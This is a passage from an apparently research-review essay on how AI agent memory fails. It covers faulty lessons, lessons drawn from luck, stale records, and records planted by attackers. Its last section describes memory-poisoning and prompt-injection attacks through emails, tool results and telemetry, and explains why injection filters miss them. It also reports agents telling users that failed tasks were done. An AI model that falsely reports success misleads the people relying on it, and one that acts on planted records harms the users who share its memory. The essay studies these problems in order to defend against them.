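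Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They break one round of summarising into three probabilities:

- q, the chance that the logs include a run in which the agent had a faulty lesson in front of it
- α, the chance that the new lesson is faulty, given such logs
- η, the chance that the system stores this faulty lesson

The chance that a faulty lesson enters the store by this route is then q × α × η. With made-up values of 60%, one third and one half, it is 10% per round. If those values stayed the same and the rounds were independent, the chance of it happening at least once in ten rounds would be about 65%. Deleting the old rule keeps it out of future runs but leaves the logs it has already influenced in place. An organisation could also exclude those logs from summarising, which lowers q, or review new lessons before storing them,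 which lowers η.

The evidence that harmful lessons give rise to more harmful lessons is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if agents had retrieved it on at least three test tasks and their success rate on those tasks was at least five percentage points lower than on the rest. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons derived from runs that had used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, by at most 55 percentage points. But agents could retrieve related lessons for a difficult type of task and also fail at it often, which would produce the same pattern without any inherited error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and do not report group sizes.

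Their comparison of memory designs has better controls. They used three text-based benchmarks (household chores, online shopping and school science) and three open-weight models, giving nine settings. The agent worked through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, updating its memory as it went. They then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The design they recommend, called Anti-Persistence, stores raw runs and their outcomes. For each new task, it either shows the agent similar runs directly or uses them to write fresh guidance, which it then discards.

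| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Raw runs and lessons | 49.3% |
| Raw runs | 53.5% |
| Raw runs, with lessons discarded after use | 59.9% |

Agents did better on average with every kind of memory than with none, so any errors in the stored lessons usually reduced the benefit of memory without cancelling it. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout, which solved 9.4% of the science tasks without memory and only 7.2% when it kept both runs and lessons.

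In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues let the agent write guidance in both conditions and changed only whether it kept the guidance for later tasks. When the agent kept it, Llama 4 Scout's success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7% on household tasks and from 46.3% to 34.0% on shopping tasks. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next's rate fell less, from 96.0% to 92.7% on household tasks and from 54.0% to 47.3% on shopping tasks.

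Having GPT-5.5 screen new lessons before storage gave mixed results. On the shopping tasks, an agent that kept only lessons improved from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding a fixed set of the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. A lesson that passes review can evidently still be the wrong one to show an agent on a particular task.

The advantage of discarding lessons may depend on the setting that controls how quickly the system discounts old feedback when it decides how to use past runs. Wang and colleagues tried three alternatives to their default setting with Qwen3-Coder-Next, and on the shopping tasks all three scored lower (44.7% to 48.7%) than storing raw runs (50.7%).

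These results also seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose agent did best with distilled playbooks and worst with raw histories. One difference is that an SDO playbook includes instructions for confirming its cause in the live system, while the agent in the other study uses stored lessons without an equivalent check. A record of household chores in a text game is also much simpler than the log of a multi-fault outage. I expect the check to matter more than the format, but neither study tested the check on its own.

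### Lessons drawn from luck

An agent can also learn something false without having made a mistake. Chance sometimes makes a good decision fail or a bad one work. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a language model turns these chance outcomes into advice that changes its next decision.

The experiment used 256 fictional routine jobs, such as exporting data or rebuilding a search index. Each job had two interchangeable tools and a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. One tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its runs and the other in 50–70%. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run with one of the tools, which ended in either success or a temporary failure. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, using the instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory method. A fresh session of the same model saw the log, the previous result and one memory item, and chose a tool for the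 next run. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers in total.

After a chance failure of the better tool, the models switched to the worse one 11.6% of the time if they had the lesson, and 0.4% of the time if they had an irrelevant note instead. After a success, both rates were 0.1%. Nakayashiki's main measure takes the effect of the failure with the lesson and subtracts its effect without the lesson:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

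The 95% interval is 9.7 to 12.6. The lesson contained no new evidence about the tools, because the model already had the log and information about the failure.

Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, the models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. This is only partly reassuring, because the models could see hundreds of logged runs showing that the other tool was better. An incident agent is unlikely to have a log of 300 restarts and 300 rollbacks for the same fault. If a restart coincides with a fall in traffic, the resulting lesson may be all the evidence the agent has.

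In three of the published examples, the lesson reasonably advised switching tools after an error during a run, but the model applied that advice to its first choice in the next run. In the payments case, "if the rollback fails, try a restart" would become "start with a restart". The previous result mattered too. When models read the same lessons after the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

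The models differed widely. After reading their own lessons from a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described the single failure as "expected variance". Kimi K3 never chose the worse tool in 1,024 trials when told only to use it, but chose it 12.5% of the time after reading its own lesson from a failure. Since each model read only its own lessons, the experiment can't show whether the weaker models wrote worse lessons or read them less critically.

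Some of these choices may not have been errors. The effect was only 4.2 points in the half of the jobs where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. It was 18.1 points in the other half, where an agent could reasonably infer from a recent failure that the tool was currently broken. Real incident records are probably closer to the logs in that second half, because they seldom establish whether a failed repair was bad luck.

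Nakayashiki added three sentences to the lesson writer's instructions, asking it to judge the decision by what was known at the time, and the rate after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. The rate fell to 3.1% with a single instruction that covered both successes and failures and allowed the answer that nothing needed to change. Neither version clearly helped Mistral Large 4, whose rate stayed between 15% and 18%.

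### A leaked answer on GitLab

Lucky successes did cause trouble in a web-browsing experiment where the agent had no such log. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a lesson-writing system of the same name on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites. An official scoring program accepted 7,937 of the recorded attempts, and an AI judge flagged 412 of these, about 5%, as successes for the wrong reasons. In 345 of the 412, the agent had given no answer. Often the expected answer was "N/A", and the scoring program had accepted a blank. Two people checked a sample and confirmed 86 of the 94 flagged attempts on which they reached a clear agreement.

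One such task, on a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, was to find which projects with more than 100 stars the user had contributed to. The expected answer was "N/A", because there were none. In an early version of Hippo, the model that wrote the lessons had access to this answer, and it wrote a lesson to return "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. The agent retrieved the lesson for three related tasks whose answers were actual projects, returned "N/A" each time, and failed all 24 attempts.

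The lesson was literally true, but it left out how to check whether any project passed the threshold, which the agent needed to know. A later version of the system hid the expected answer from the lesson writer and excluded successes that the judge considered lucky. The new lesson was for the agent to open its list of projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. The agent then succeeded in all 24 attempts. Song and colleagues point out that they made both changes at once, so the example can't show whether the leaked answer or the lucky success caused the problem.

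An incident agent could easily make the same mistake, because a postmortem also contains the final answer. If the agent writes its lesson from the finished report, it may store "high connections mean an overloaded database" and omit the measurements that led the responders to that conclusion. Meta's Diviner partly avoids this problem by storing the evidence that distinguished the accepted cause from other possible causes.

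Song and colleagues also followed several memory systems over a long series of coding tasks. ReasoningBank and another published method, Agent Workflow Memory, improved the agent at first, but later the agent did worse with them than with no memory. Hippo compares each new lesson with the existing ones, merges duplicates and states when each lesson applies. After 400 tasks, it solved 82% of a set of unseen tasks, compared with 66% for a version that only added lessons. It had kept 83 lessons, compared with 665 for ReasoningBank.

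False lessons may explain the decline of the other methods, but useful lessons may also have become harder to retrieve as the stores grew. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Revising stored lessons can also lower performance. A version of Hippo that repeatedly rewrote its existing lessons solved 54.6% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 64.2% with no memory.

### Changing only the recorded cause

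None of these five studies changed the recorded root causes in a store of incidents while keeping everything else the same. Li and colleagues used realistic incidents, but the errors in their stores were accidental and mixed with poor retrieval. Xiong and colleagues corrupted stored records, but by adding random noise to driving paths.

The closest match is a small experiment by Wang and colleagues. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of rules for the same situations, one correct and one incorrect, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks in a simulated world of everyday apps. It succeeded in 40.0% of them with the correct rules, 23.0% with no rules and 20.0% with the incorrect rules. The 20-point gap between correct and incorrect rules suggests that a record's content matters a lot. The 3-point gap between incorrect rules and no rules is about one task, so the experiment doesn't establish that a wrong record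 is worse than none. The experiment also tested instructions for routine tasks, where a bad rule may produce an error message straight away. In a real incident, a wrong fix can instead appear to work, as when a restart hides a leak.

A proper test would run an agent on the same incidents several times with the same past records, replacing the true cause with a plausible wrong one in, for example, none, a tenth or a third of the records. The recorded symptoms, repairs and outcomes would not change. In half of the runs, the agent would have to check a record's cause against the live system before acting, which would show how many wrong records the check catches.

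The test would have to be larger than the existing ones. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size d from a success rate p, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

incidents. Starting from the 62.7% that Li and colleagues measured without memory, a 10-point drop would take about 370 incidents per group and a 5-point drop about 1,500. Running the same incidents in every group would reduce these numbers somewhat. With two separate groups of 200, a researcher could reliably detect only a drop of about 14 points.

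## Experiments with records that have gone out of date

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested stale records in *Experience Rot*. They let agents gain correct experience with a tool, then changed the tool without warning.

### The same experience before and after a change

The experiments used a small calendar, a task list and a mail client built for agents to operate. Each had pairs of versions that differed in one detail. For example, the field where the agent enters an event's participants was called "attendees" in one version of the calendar and "guests" in the other. Other pairs differed in whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, or whether the length of an event was in minutes or seconds.

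The agent's final task, such as scheduling a meeting, was the same in three conditions:

- no experience, where the agent had no earlier task
- valid experience, where the agent had just done a similar task on the same version
- outdated experience, where the agent had just done a similar task on the other version

Xu and colleagues counted an earlier task only if the agent had completed it correctly, so the outdated experience was always true when the agent acquired it. They ran each change in both directions, so that neither version's difficulty could explain the results. They tested six models, in 12,624 runs across all the experiments.

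The changes were silent. If an agent used the old field, the service accepted the request, ignored the field and returned the usual confirmation. SilentProbe, a study that Xu and colleagues cite, found that four of five production interfaces also ignored an unrecognised field.

| What the agent could find out | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% |
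| New field or value only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| New field or value also in the tool's definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| New meaning of a number only in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |

Incomplete documentation might define a priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 or 4 is highest. In this setting, the request for the earlier task explained the number, but the final request didn't. Agents without experience relied on the usual convention. They always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. Agents with valid experience didn't have to guess, while those with outdated experience did 40 points worse than those with none.

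The practitioner who called stale runbooks "arguably worse than none" had no such comparison, but this one supports the claim, at least for silent changes. When the documentation was incomplete, following the earlier experience was a sensible first step, because the agents could learn only from the result that it was out of date. The results with complete documentation are more worrying, because the agents could have found the right answer before acting.

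An incident record could fail in the same way. Suppose an entry says to set the payments time-out to 30, but the tool that sets it has since switched from seconds to milliseconds. An agent that followed the entry would set a time-out of 30 milliseconds, and nearly every payment would fail.

### Copying without checking

In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had scheduled an event using "attendees" before the field was renamed "guests". The tool definition in its input for the next request listed "guests", but the agent wrote "attendees" again. The calendar stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user it had scheduled it. Without the earlier task, the same model used "guests" and succeeded.

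Agents with experience searched the documentation before their first change in at most 6% of runs, whether or not the experience was still valid. Agents without experience did so in every run where only the documentation named the fields, and in 70% of runs where the meaning of a number had changed. In one run, a GLM agent noted that a field had disappeared from the definition but used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

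When runs with outdated experience failed, the agent's final message still said the task was done in 347 of 348 cases with complete documentation and 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation. An agent that wrote its records from these messages would store nearly every failure as another success. The agents' reasoning was also little help in spotting the problem, because they referred to the earlier task about as often when it was outdated (25% of runs) as when it was valid (24%).

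An agent's success depended mostly on whether it read back the stored result. When the tool definition listed the new field or value, or a number had changed its meaning, agents used the old form in 281 runs. They read back the result in 97 of those runs and recovered in 94. In the 184 runs where they didn't read it back, they failed in 183. Qwen3.8-Flash read back after every change and always succeeded in this setting, while MiniMax-M3 never read back and succeeded 5% of the time. The averages therefore depend heavily on which six models Xu and colleagues chose.

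More experience made matters worse. Success in this setting fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

Most of these tests kept the earlier task in the same conversation, whereas an incident agent usually retrieves a record from an earlier session. Xu and colleagues compared several ways of keeping the experience, using tasks that the agent could rarely do without its memory. Outdated experience lowered the success rate, compared with valid experience, by 53 percentage points when the experience was in the conversation, 30 when the agent had saved a script with a note, 27 when it had written a memory file, and 20 when the system retrieved the best-matching entries from that file. The headline figures may therefore overstate the problem for incident records, but a 20-point drop is still large.

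### Remedies and their cost

Xu and colleagues tried several additions to the final task. The agents had outdated experience in every case.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% | 4.0 and 4.8 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | not tested | 3.9 |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation first | 29% | not tested | 4.0 |
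| Same instruction beside the request | 99% | 25% | 3.7 and 5.1 |
| Instruction to read back and correct the result | 91% | 69% | 6.5 and 10.6 |
| Service returns what it stored | 79% | not tested | 4.6 |

Where the last column has two numbers, they are for complete and incomplete documentation.

Announcing the update barely helped, and the standing instruction at the start of the conversation lowered success. Agents followed that instruction in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final ones, presumably because they had already read the documentation once and assumed that version was still current.

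Placing the instruction beside the request made every agent search, but searching helped only if the documentation contained the answer. The documentation was also always up to date in these tests, unlike the wiki behind Amazon's incident.

Reading back the result worked in both settings, but took more than twice as many model calls as the same tasks with valid experience (2.9 and 3.1). The agent also usually made the wrong change before correcting it. That does little harm in a calendar, but an agent repairing a live service can't always undo a mistake. When the service itself returned what it had stored, success rose to 79% with fewer model calls. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received the wrong result and made no further change.

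### Histories written by researchers

Many studies of agent memory give the agent a history that the researchers wrote. Xu and colleagues compared such histories with the agents' own experience. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 88% of the time when the written history included a step that read back the result, 58% when that step was removed, and 46% when they had done the earlier task themselves.

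The agents had copied the check along with the outdated call. They read back their own result in 84% of runs after a history with the check, and in 30% after their own earlier task. A study that used histories with the check would have estimated the harm from outdated experience at 11 percentage points instead of 54.

The same result suggests a possible low-effort remedy. If agents copy a check from their history, an organisation could write one into every repair record. Li and colleagues do something similar by including a test for the assumed cause in each playbook. Xu and colleagues didn't try adding checks to a store of retrieved records, so the benefit there is unknown.

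### Do models notice that a record is out of date?

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, an agent could discover the change by reading documentation or inspecting a result. Often, though, the evidence is a remark about something else in a later record. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models draw the right conclusion from such remarks, using 400 scenarios that involve a personal assistant. In one, a user says that they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg, but never says that they have stopped cycling.

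Each scenario comes with three kinds of question. For example, the direct question is whether the user still cycles to work. The question with a false premise is a request for a bike maintenance plan, with the claim that the user rides every day. The open request is for a commuting plan for the week.

The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 55.2%:

| Type of change | Direct question | False premise | Open request |
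|---|---|---|---|
| New information about the same fact | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Change with a knock-on effect | 69% | 14% | 55% |

Most of the others did much worse, including GPT-5.4 at 15.7%. All the models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

The low scores on false premises matter for incident response because engineers often include a diagnosis in their request. If an engineer writes "the payments database is overloaded again, please deal with it", the agent has to question the diagnosis before it can help. Knock-on effects are also common. For example, moving payments to a larger database can make old entries that recommend a restart out of date, and the ticket for the move is unlikely to mention them all.

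Better retrieval alone may not prevent errors from outdated records. LightMem, the strongest existing memory system in the study, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of direct questions, but 56.1% of those answers were still wrong. The problem began earlier. When the new information arrived, LightMem often found the old record but judged only 3.3% of the time that it needed updating.

Chao and colleagues therefore built CUPMEM, which reviews old records whenever it stores new information. A model classifies each record that might be affected as still valid, out of date, replaced or uncertain. This raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 8.7% to 68.0%, but every update requires extra model judgements. CUPMEM mostly helped with direct questions and false premises. On open requests, it scored only 32% for new information about the same fact and 43% for knock-on effects.

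### Larger models and misleading dates

In STALE, the larger Qwen3.5 model did better, scoring 31.3% with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) compared with 14.6% for the model with 9 billion. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, found a less reassuring pattern in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

In one of Hu and Ramachandran's tests, the model had to book a room using a current calendar entry for Room B and an old note naming Room A. When such notes were plainly old, the smallest of the four models followed them 19% of the time, and the other three almost never did. They then made the notes look more credible, partly by dating them later than the current information. When the notes looked most credible, the models followed them 63%, 72%, 93% and 100% of the time, from smallest to largest.

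The larger models could read the dates and relied on them. That is usually sensible, but a date can mislead even when nobody intends it to. For example, if an agent copies last year's diagnosis into today's incident report, the old diagnosis will carry today's date.

In another test, models followed outdated notes 92% to 100% of the time. The note was the only relevant information they had, so the result is weak evidence about whether they notice outdated information. Hu and Ramachandran also tested only small models, and the results may not apply to the much larger ones that companies use for incident response.

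### Choosing between two versions

Many stores contain both the old and the new version of a fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) is a test built from 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. In a hypothetical example, a store holds an older statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a newer one that he rides for TotalEnergies. Both match the question "Which team does Sagan ride for now?" about equally well. On 468 test questions, similarity search ranked an outdated statement first 53% of the time.

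Putting the newer of the top two results first raised the share of questions whose top result was current from 46.4% to 92.5%. When models read the top five results without dates, this reordering raised GLM-4.6's accuracy from 61.1% to 67.7% but lowered that of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters from 55.8% to 32.9%. The outdated results were still in the input, and Qwen was sensitive to the order of the results. Reversing that order changed its 22.9-point loss to a 13.9-point gain.

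A simpler fix was to show the year beside each statement. Both models then answered about 94% to 96% of questions correctly, with or without the reordering. This takes almost no extra work, but it needs reliable dates. The years in this test came from Wikidata and recorded when each fact was true, whereas an incident record usually has only the date it was written.

An outdated statement can do more harm than an irrelevant one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. Two Qwen models answered all 74 questions correctly when they were given the current fact and three unrelated statements. When an outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and 87.8% for Qwen3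 with 14 billion.

However, the "current" facts were invented and often contradicted common knowledge. In one, Thomas Kyd replaced Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models may have chosen Beaumarchais because they had learned the name in training, so the experiment probably overstates how much an outdated record influences them.

A memory system can avoid choosing between versions by removing the old one when a new one arrives, provided it recognises that both describe the same fact. With Murshed's exact name matching, a current statement ranked first 97.2% of the time when every statement used the subject's full name. This fell to 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Matching names more loosely, in both the stored statements and the question, raised it to 83.1%. Engineers also use several names for the same service,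 so an incident store would face this problem.

Commercial and open-source memory systems don't always use the information they store. In a smaller test by Murshed, Graphiti marked outdated facts correctly in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search didn't use the marks and ranked a current fact first only 34.7% of the time. When the search used the marks, this rose to 83.3%. Removing outdated facts also carries a risk. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method that edits or deletes old facts when new ones arrive. With the smaller of two models making the decisions, the search results contained no version, old or new, of 13.3% of the facts.

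All these methods work only if someone has stored the new fact. In the payments example, the company enlarged the database, but nobody wrote an entry about it.

### Ageing by type of fact

Systems that discount records by age can do so even when no newer version exists. Agrawal and Babu multiply a record's similarity score by a weight of 2^(−age / half-life). After 180 days, a note with a 90-day half-life has a weight of 25%, while a note with a five-year half-life has a weight of about 93%.

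| Type of note | Example | Half-life | Weight after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| System structure | How a database table is divided | 5 years | 93% |
| Usual behaviour | Seasonal traffic | 2 years | 84% |
| Context | A team's procedures | 90 days | 25% |
| Particular incident | Releases frozen until Friday | 7 days | almost 0 |

The weight would equal the chance that a note was still true if facts of each type changed at random at a steady rate, with half of them changing within one half-life. Real systems don't change so evenly. An upgrade can make a structural note false overnight, but the note would still have 93% of its weight six months later. With a similarity of 0.8, it would score about 0.75, while a valid note about a team's procedures with a similarity of 0.9 would score only 0.23.

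Giving notes different half-lives helped in Agrawal and Babu's test on an artificial store of 1,000 notes. On average, 53.2% of the top five results were relevant, compared with 45.7% when notes didn't age and 39.4% when they all aged at the same rate.

The system also returned stale facts in 0% of cases, compared with 36% for a baseline that worked like an ordinary wiki. Agrawal and Babu acknowledge that the 0% follows from the design. The system groups notes by topic and type and returns only the newest unexpired note in each group, so it never returns the older of two competing notes. The test counted a note as stale if newer evidence in the store contradicted it. The old payments entry would also pass this test, because nothing newer in the store contradicts it.

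A note's half-life also depends on the rules that sort notes into the four types. A temporary workaround filed under system structure will keep most of its weight for years, while a useful repair filed as a note on a particular incident will lose about 95% of its weight in a month.

### The case for keeping unused records

Some systems go further and delete records that agents don't use. In *FadeMem* (2026), each memory has a strength that falls over time and rises whenever the agent uses the memory. The system deletes a memory when its strength drops below a threshold or when the agent hasn't used it for too long.

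Li and colleagues argue that deleting the least-used records removes the wrong ones, because the playbook for a yearly fault may save the most time per use. In a hypothetical case, this rule would delete a playbook that saves five hours once a year before one that saves two minutes every week, or 104 minutes a year.

How often a record is used is also poor evidence that it is true. The old payments entry matches almost any slowdown, so an agent might retrieve it every week. Under FadeMem's rule, each use would strengthen the entry.

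Li and colleagues argue this but didn't test a version of their system that deletes unused playbooks. Xiong and colleagues found that deleting rarely retrieved records usually lowered performance by less than two percentage points, which seems to favour deletion. But an average over many tasks hardly changes when an agent fails on one rare case, even if that case is a day-long outage. FadeMem's evaluation covered 30 days, which is too short to include a yearly fault.

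Keeping everything also has a drawback, because a larger store makes a search more likely to return something irrelevant. The Self-Defining Operator limits this drawback, because a detector that goes all year without firing uses no model calls.

### Reviewing records when the code changes

Li and colleagues instead look for a reason to doubt a record. The Self-Defining Operator keeps its memory in the same version-controlled repository as the application's code. When someone changes the code, the system compares the old and new versions. If the change removes or renames something that a playbook or detector refers to, the system marks that entry for review.

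The agent reviews marked entries when it next updates its memory, normally after it resolves an incident. It could therefore encounter a marked entry during that incident, before the review. It should still catch the problem if it confirms the playbook's condition in the live system, as its instructions require.

This method works well for renamed settings and deleted services. It misses changes that leave every name the same, such as a larger database or a number with a new meaning. It also misses changes outside the repository, such as growth in traffic or a supplier's update. It has relatively little to match in playbooks, because they use placeholders instead of the names of particular services.

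*MemTrace* (2026) describes a broader trigger for coding agents. The system links each stored record to particular files and notes when one of them changes. In one case study, it marked 15 pieces of evidence as no longer valid after an edit to a linked test file. This method could catch a change of database size in a configuration file, even if no name changed. But an edit to a linked file may have nothing to do with the record, so the method will probably raise more false alarms.

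An organisation can also search for existing stale references. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes a script that extracts every file path from the instructions programmers write for coding agents and flags any path that used to exist in the repository but no longer does. Two coding agents then check that the instructions still present the flagged path as current, since a document may mention an old path as history.

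### What each method misses

Three invented records illustrate the differences. The first is the old payments entry, after an unrecorded upgrade that didn't change the database's name. The second refers to a setting that a programmer renamed yesterday. The third is a playbook for a year-end fault, and the playbook is still valid but hasn't been used for 11 months.

| Method | Larger database | Renamed setting | Year-end playbook |
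|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing by type | Misses it if filed as structure | Misses it after one day | Keeps it only if filed under a long half-life |
| Returning only the newest version | Misses it | Misses it until someone stores the new name | Keeps it |
| Deleting unused records | Misses it while the entry keeps matching | Misses it if the record is in use | Deletes it |
| Review when a name changes | Misses it | Catches it | Keeps it |
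| Review when a linked file changes | Catches it if the size is in a linked file | Catches it if the setting is in a linked file | Keeps it |
| Check of the live system before acting | Catches it if the check covers capacity | Catches it if the check looks up the setting | Keeps it |

A live check can catch both stale records without losing the valid one, but it takes time in every incident, even when the record is still correct. When Xu and colleagues told agents with valid experience to read the documentation first, success stayed at 100%, but model calls rose from 2.9 to 3.6 per task and input text rose by 40%. An organisation could reduce this work by checking most thoroughly when a code change has marked a record for review. It would still need a basic check for unmarked records, because growth in the database would not mark a record for review.

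## Experiments in which an attacker plants records

Checking an old record against the live system works less well when an attacker has written the record to pass the check. The attacker can describe symptoms that are likely to recur, a believable cause and a repair that seems to work, such as the restart that leaves the tampered release running in the payments example. Most experiments on such attacks use office assistants and chatbots, and only a few use agents that run computer systems.

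### Who can write to the memory

The studies differ a lot in what they let the attacker do. In AgentPoison, an early attack from 2024, Chen, Xiang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory. An employee who can edit the runbooks has this access, and so does a hacker who steals that employee's password.

In MINJA, an attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, the attacker only talks to the agent, as any user might, and leads it to save misleading records. Other people are at risk only if they share the agent's memory, as teams increasingly do. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that serves everyone in a Slack channel and builds up shared context. One compromised account in the channel could affect everyone else's answers.

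Much of the 2026 work assumes an attacker who has no access to the agent but can place text where the agent will read it during normal work, such as in an email, a web page, a support ticket or a log. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent disguised emails and calendar invitations to office assistants with five memory designs, each running on four models. The assistants saved the planted content about 98% of the time. When a user later made the kind of request the attack targeted, the assistants acted on the content about 60% of the time.

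### Stored, retrieved and acted on

A planted record does harm only if the system stores it, a later search returns it and the agent acts on it. The chance of harm is therefore a product of three rates, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | retrieved)

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured each stage. They joined tasks from an existing benchmark into 155 sequences of sessions, covering office work, travel, banking and Slack. In most runs, they added planted text to a single tool result in the first session and then gave the agent ordinary tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with each of five memory systems. These are the results for the 93 sequences that stayed within one type of work:

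| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on in later tasks | Acted on after tuning the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

Graphiti and Mem0 show why one success rate can mislead. A study that reported only storage would make Graphiti look far more vulnerable, at 98% compared with 61%. With all three stages, the two come out the same:

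- Graphiti: 98% × 34% × 23% ≈ 8%
- Mem0: 61% × 93% × 14% ≈ 8%

The middle rates are approximate because the study counted storage by sequence and retrieval by task. Graphiti stored nearly everything, but its search returned short facts that often left out the planted text. Mem0 lost some of the text when it extracted facts from a session, but it usually retrieved what it had stored.

The last column of the table shows results for a better-prepared attacker, who used a second model to rewrite the planted text repeatedly after trial runs in a separate test environment. With Letta, the rewriting raised the share of retrievals that the agent acted on from 24% to 64%, while the storage rate hardly changed.

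### What the MPBench average hides

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases of six types. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. The average attack success rate was 50.46%, but this measures only whether the agent stored the attacker's instruction. After each task, a judge model checked the agent's memory for the instruction or a paraphrase of it.

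The second measure, the retrieval success rate, averaged 41.05%. It is the share of cases with successful storage in which the agent's response to a related request in a new session reflected the planted instruction. It therefore measures retrieval and action together, despite its name.

HERMES was more vulnerable than OpenClaw. It stored the planted content in 66.67% of cases and later followed it in 64.70% of those, while the figures for OpenClaw were 34.25% and 17.40%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to HERMES saving information more readily and loading its saved memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves old memories only when it calls a search tool.

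One of the six types, a made-up account of a past success, closely resembles a planted incident record. Each account has a task, an approach and an outcome. HERMES stored 73% of these accounts and followed 35% of those it stored, or about 26% of all the accounts. OpenClaw followed about 4% of all the accounts.

HERMES can also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, and it treats each step that runs without an error as validated. A harmful step that causes no error could become more firmly established each time the agent uses it. MPBench has only one follow-up session per case, so it can't measure this effect.

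### Why prompt-injection filters miss planted records

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or other input to make an agent follow them. Many filters look for such instructions, but a planted record may not contain any. For example, "A restart fixed the last payments slowdown" would look ordinary in a postmortem even if it were false.

Dash and colleagues tested four filters on attacks with a visible pattern, such as a command, and on attacks disguised as facts, past cases or procedures:

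| Filter | Visible attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |

Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection rate for disguised attacks to 47%, but it then caught slightly fewer visible ones and flagged 5% of harmless text. Torres and colleagues found a larger gap in detection when they ran PromptArmor with a ChatGPT model. PromptArmor caught 85% of their planted messages when the wording was commanding and 6% when it was polite.

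Even PromptArmor's 1% false-alarm rate matters if attacks are rare. If one in every 1,000 new notes were a disguised attack, PromptArmor would flag about ten harmless notes for each attack and miss the attack more than half the time. Only about one flag in 25 would mark a real attack, and engineers might soon stop reading the flags.

Tests that end with the session can also miss damage that appears in later tasks. In MemoryDojo, the agent followed the tuned text in 4% to 26% of the sessions where it first read the text, depending on the memory system, and in 9% to 46% of later tasks. The later rate was higher for all five systems. For the untuned text, the immediate rate was higher than the later rate.

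### Attacks on operations agents

An incident agent depends on telemetry, the logs, measurements and traces that a running service produces. Some of this text comes from outsiders, because services often log parts of the requests they receive. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (USENIX Security 2026) studied attacks that use such text against AIOps, the use of AI to run IT systems. According to the summary in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), crafted requests left misleading telemetry that steered agents into compromising their own clusters of machines.

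This kind of attack can work on an agent with no memory, but memory would make its effects last longer. If a planted log line leads the agent to blame the database and the agent saves that diagnosis, it will start the next incident with a false record.

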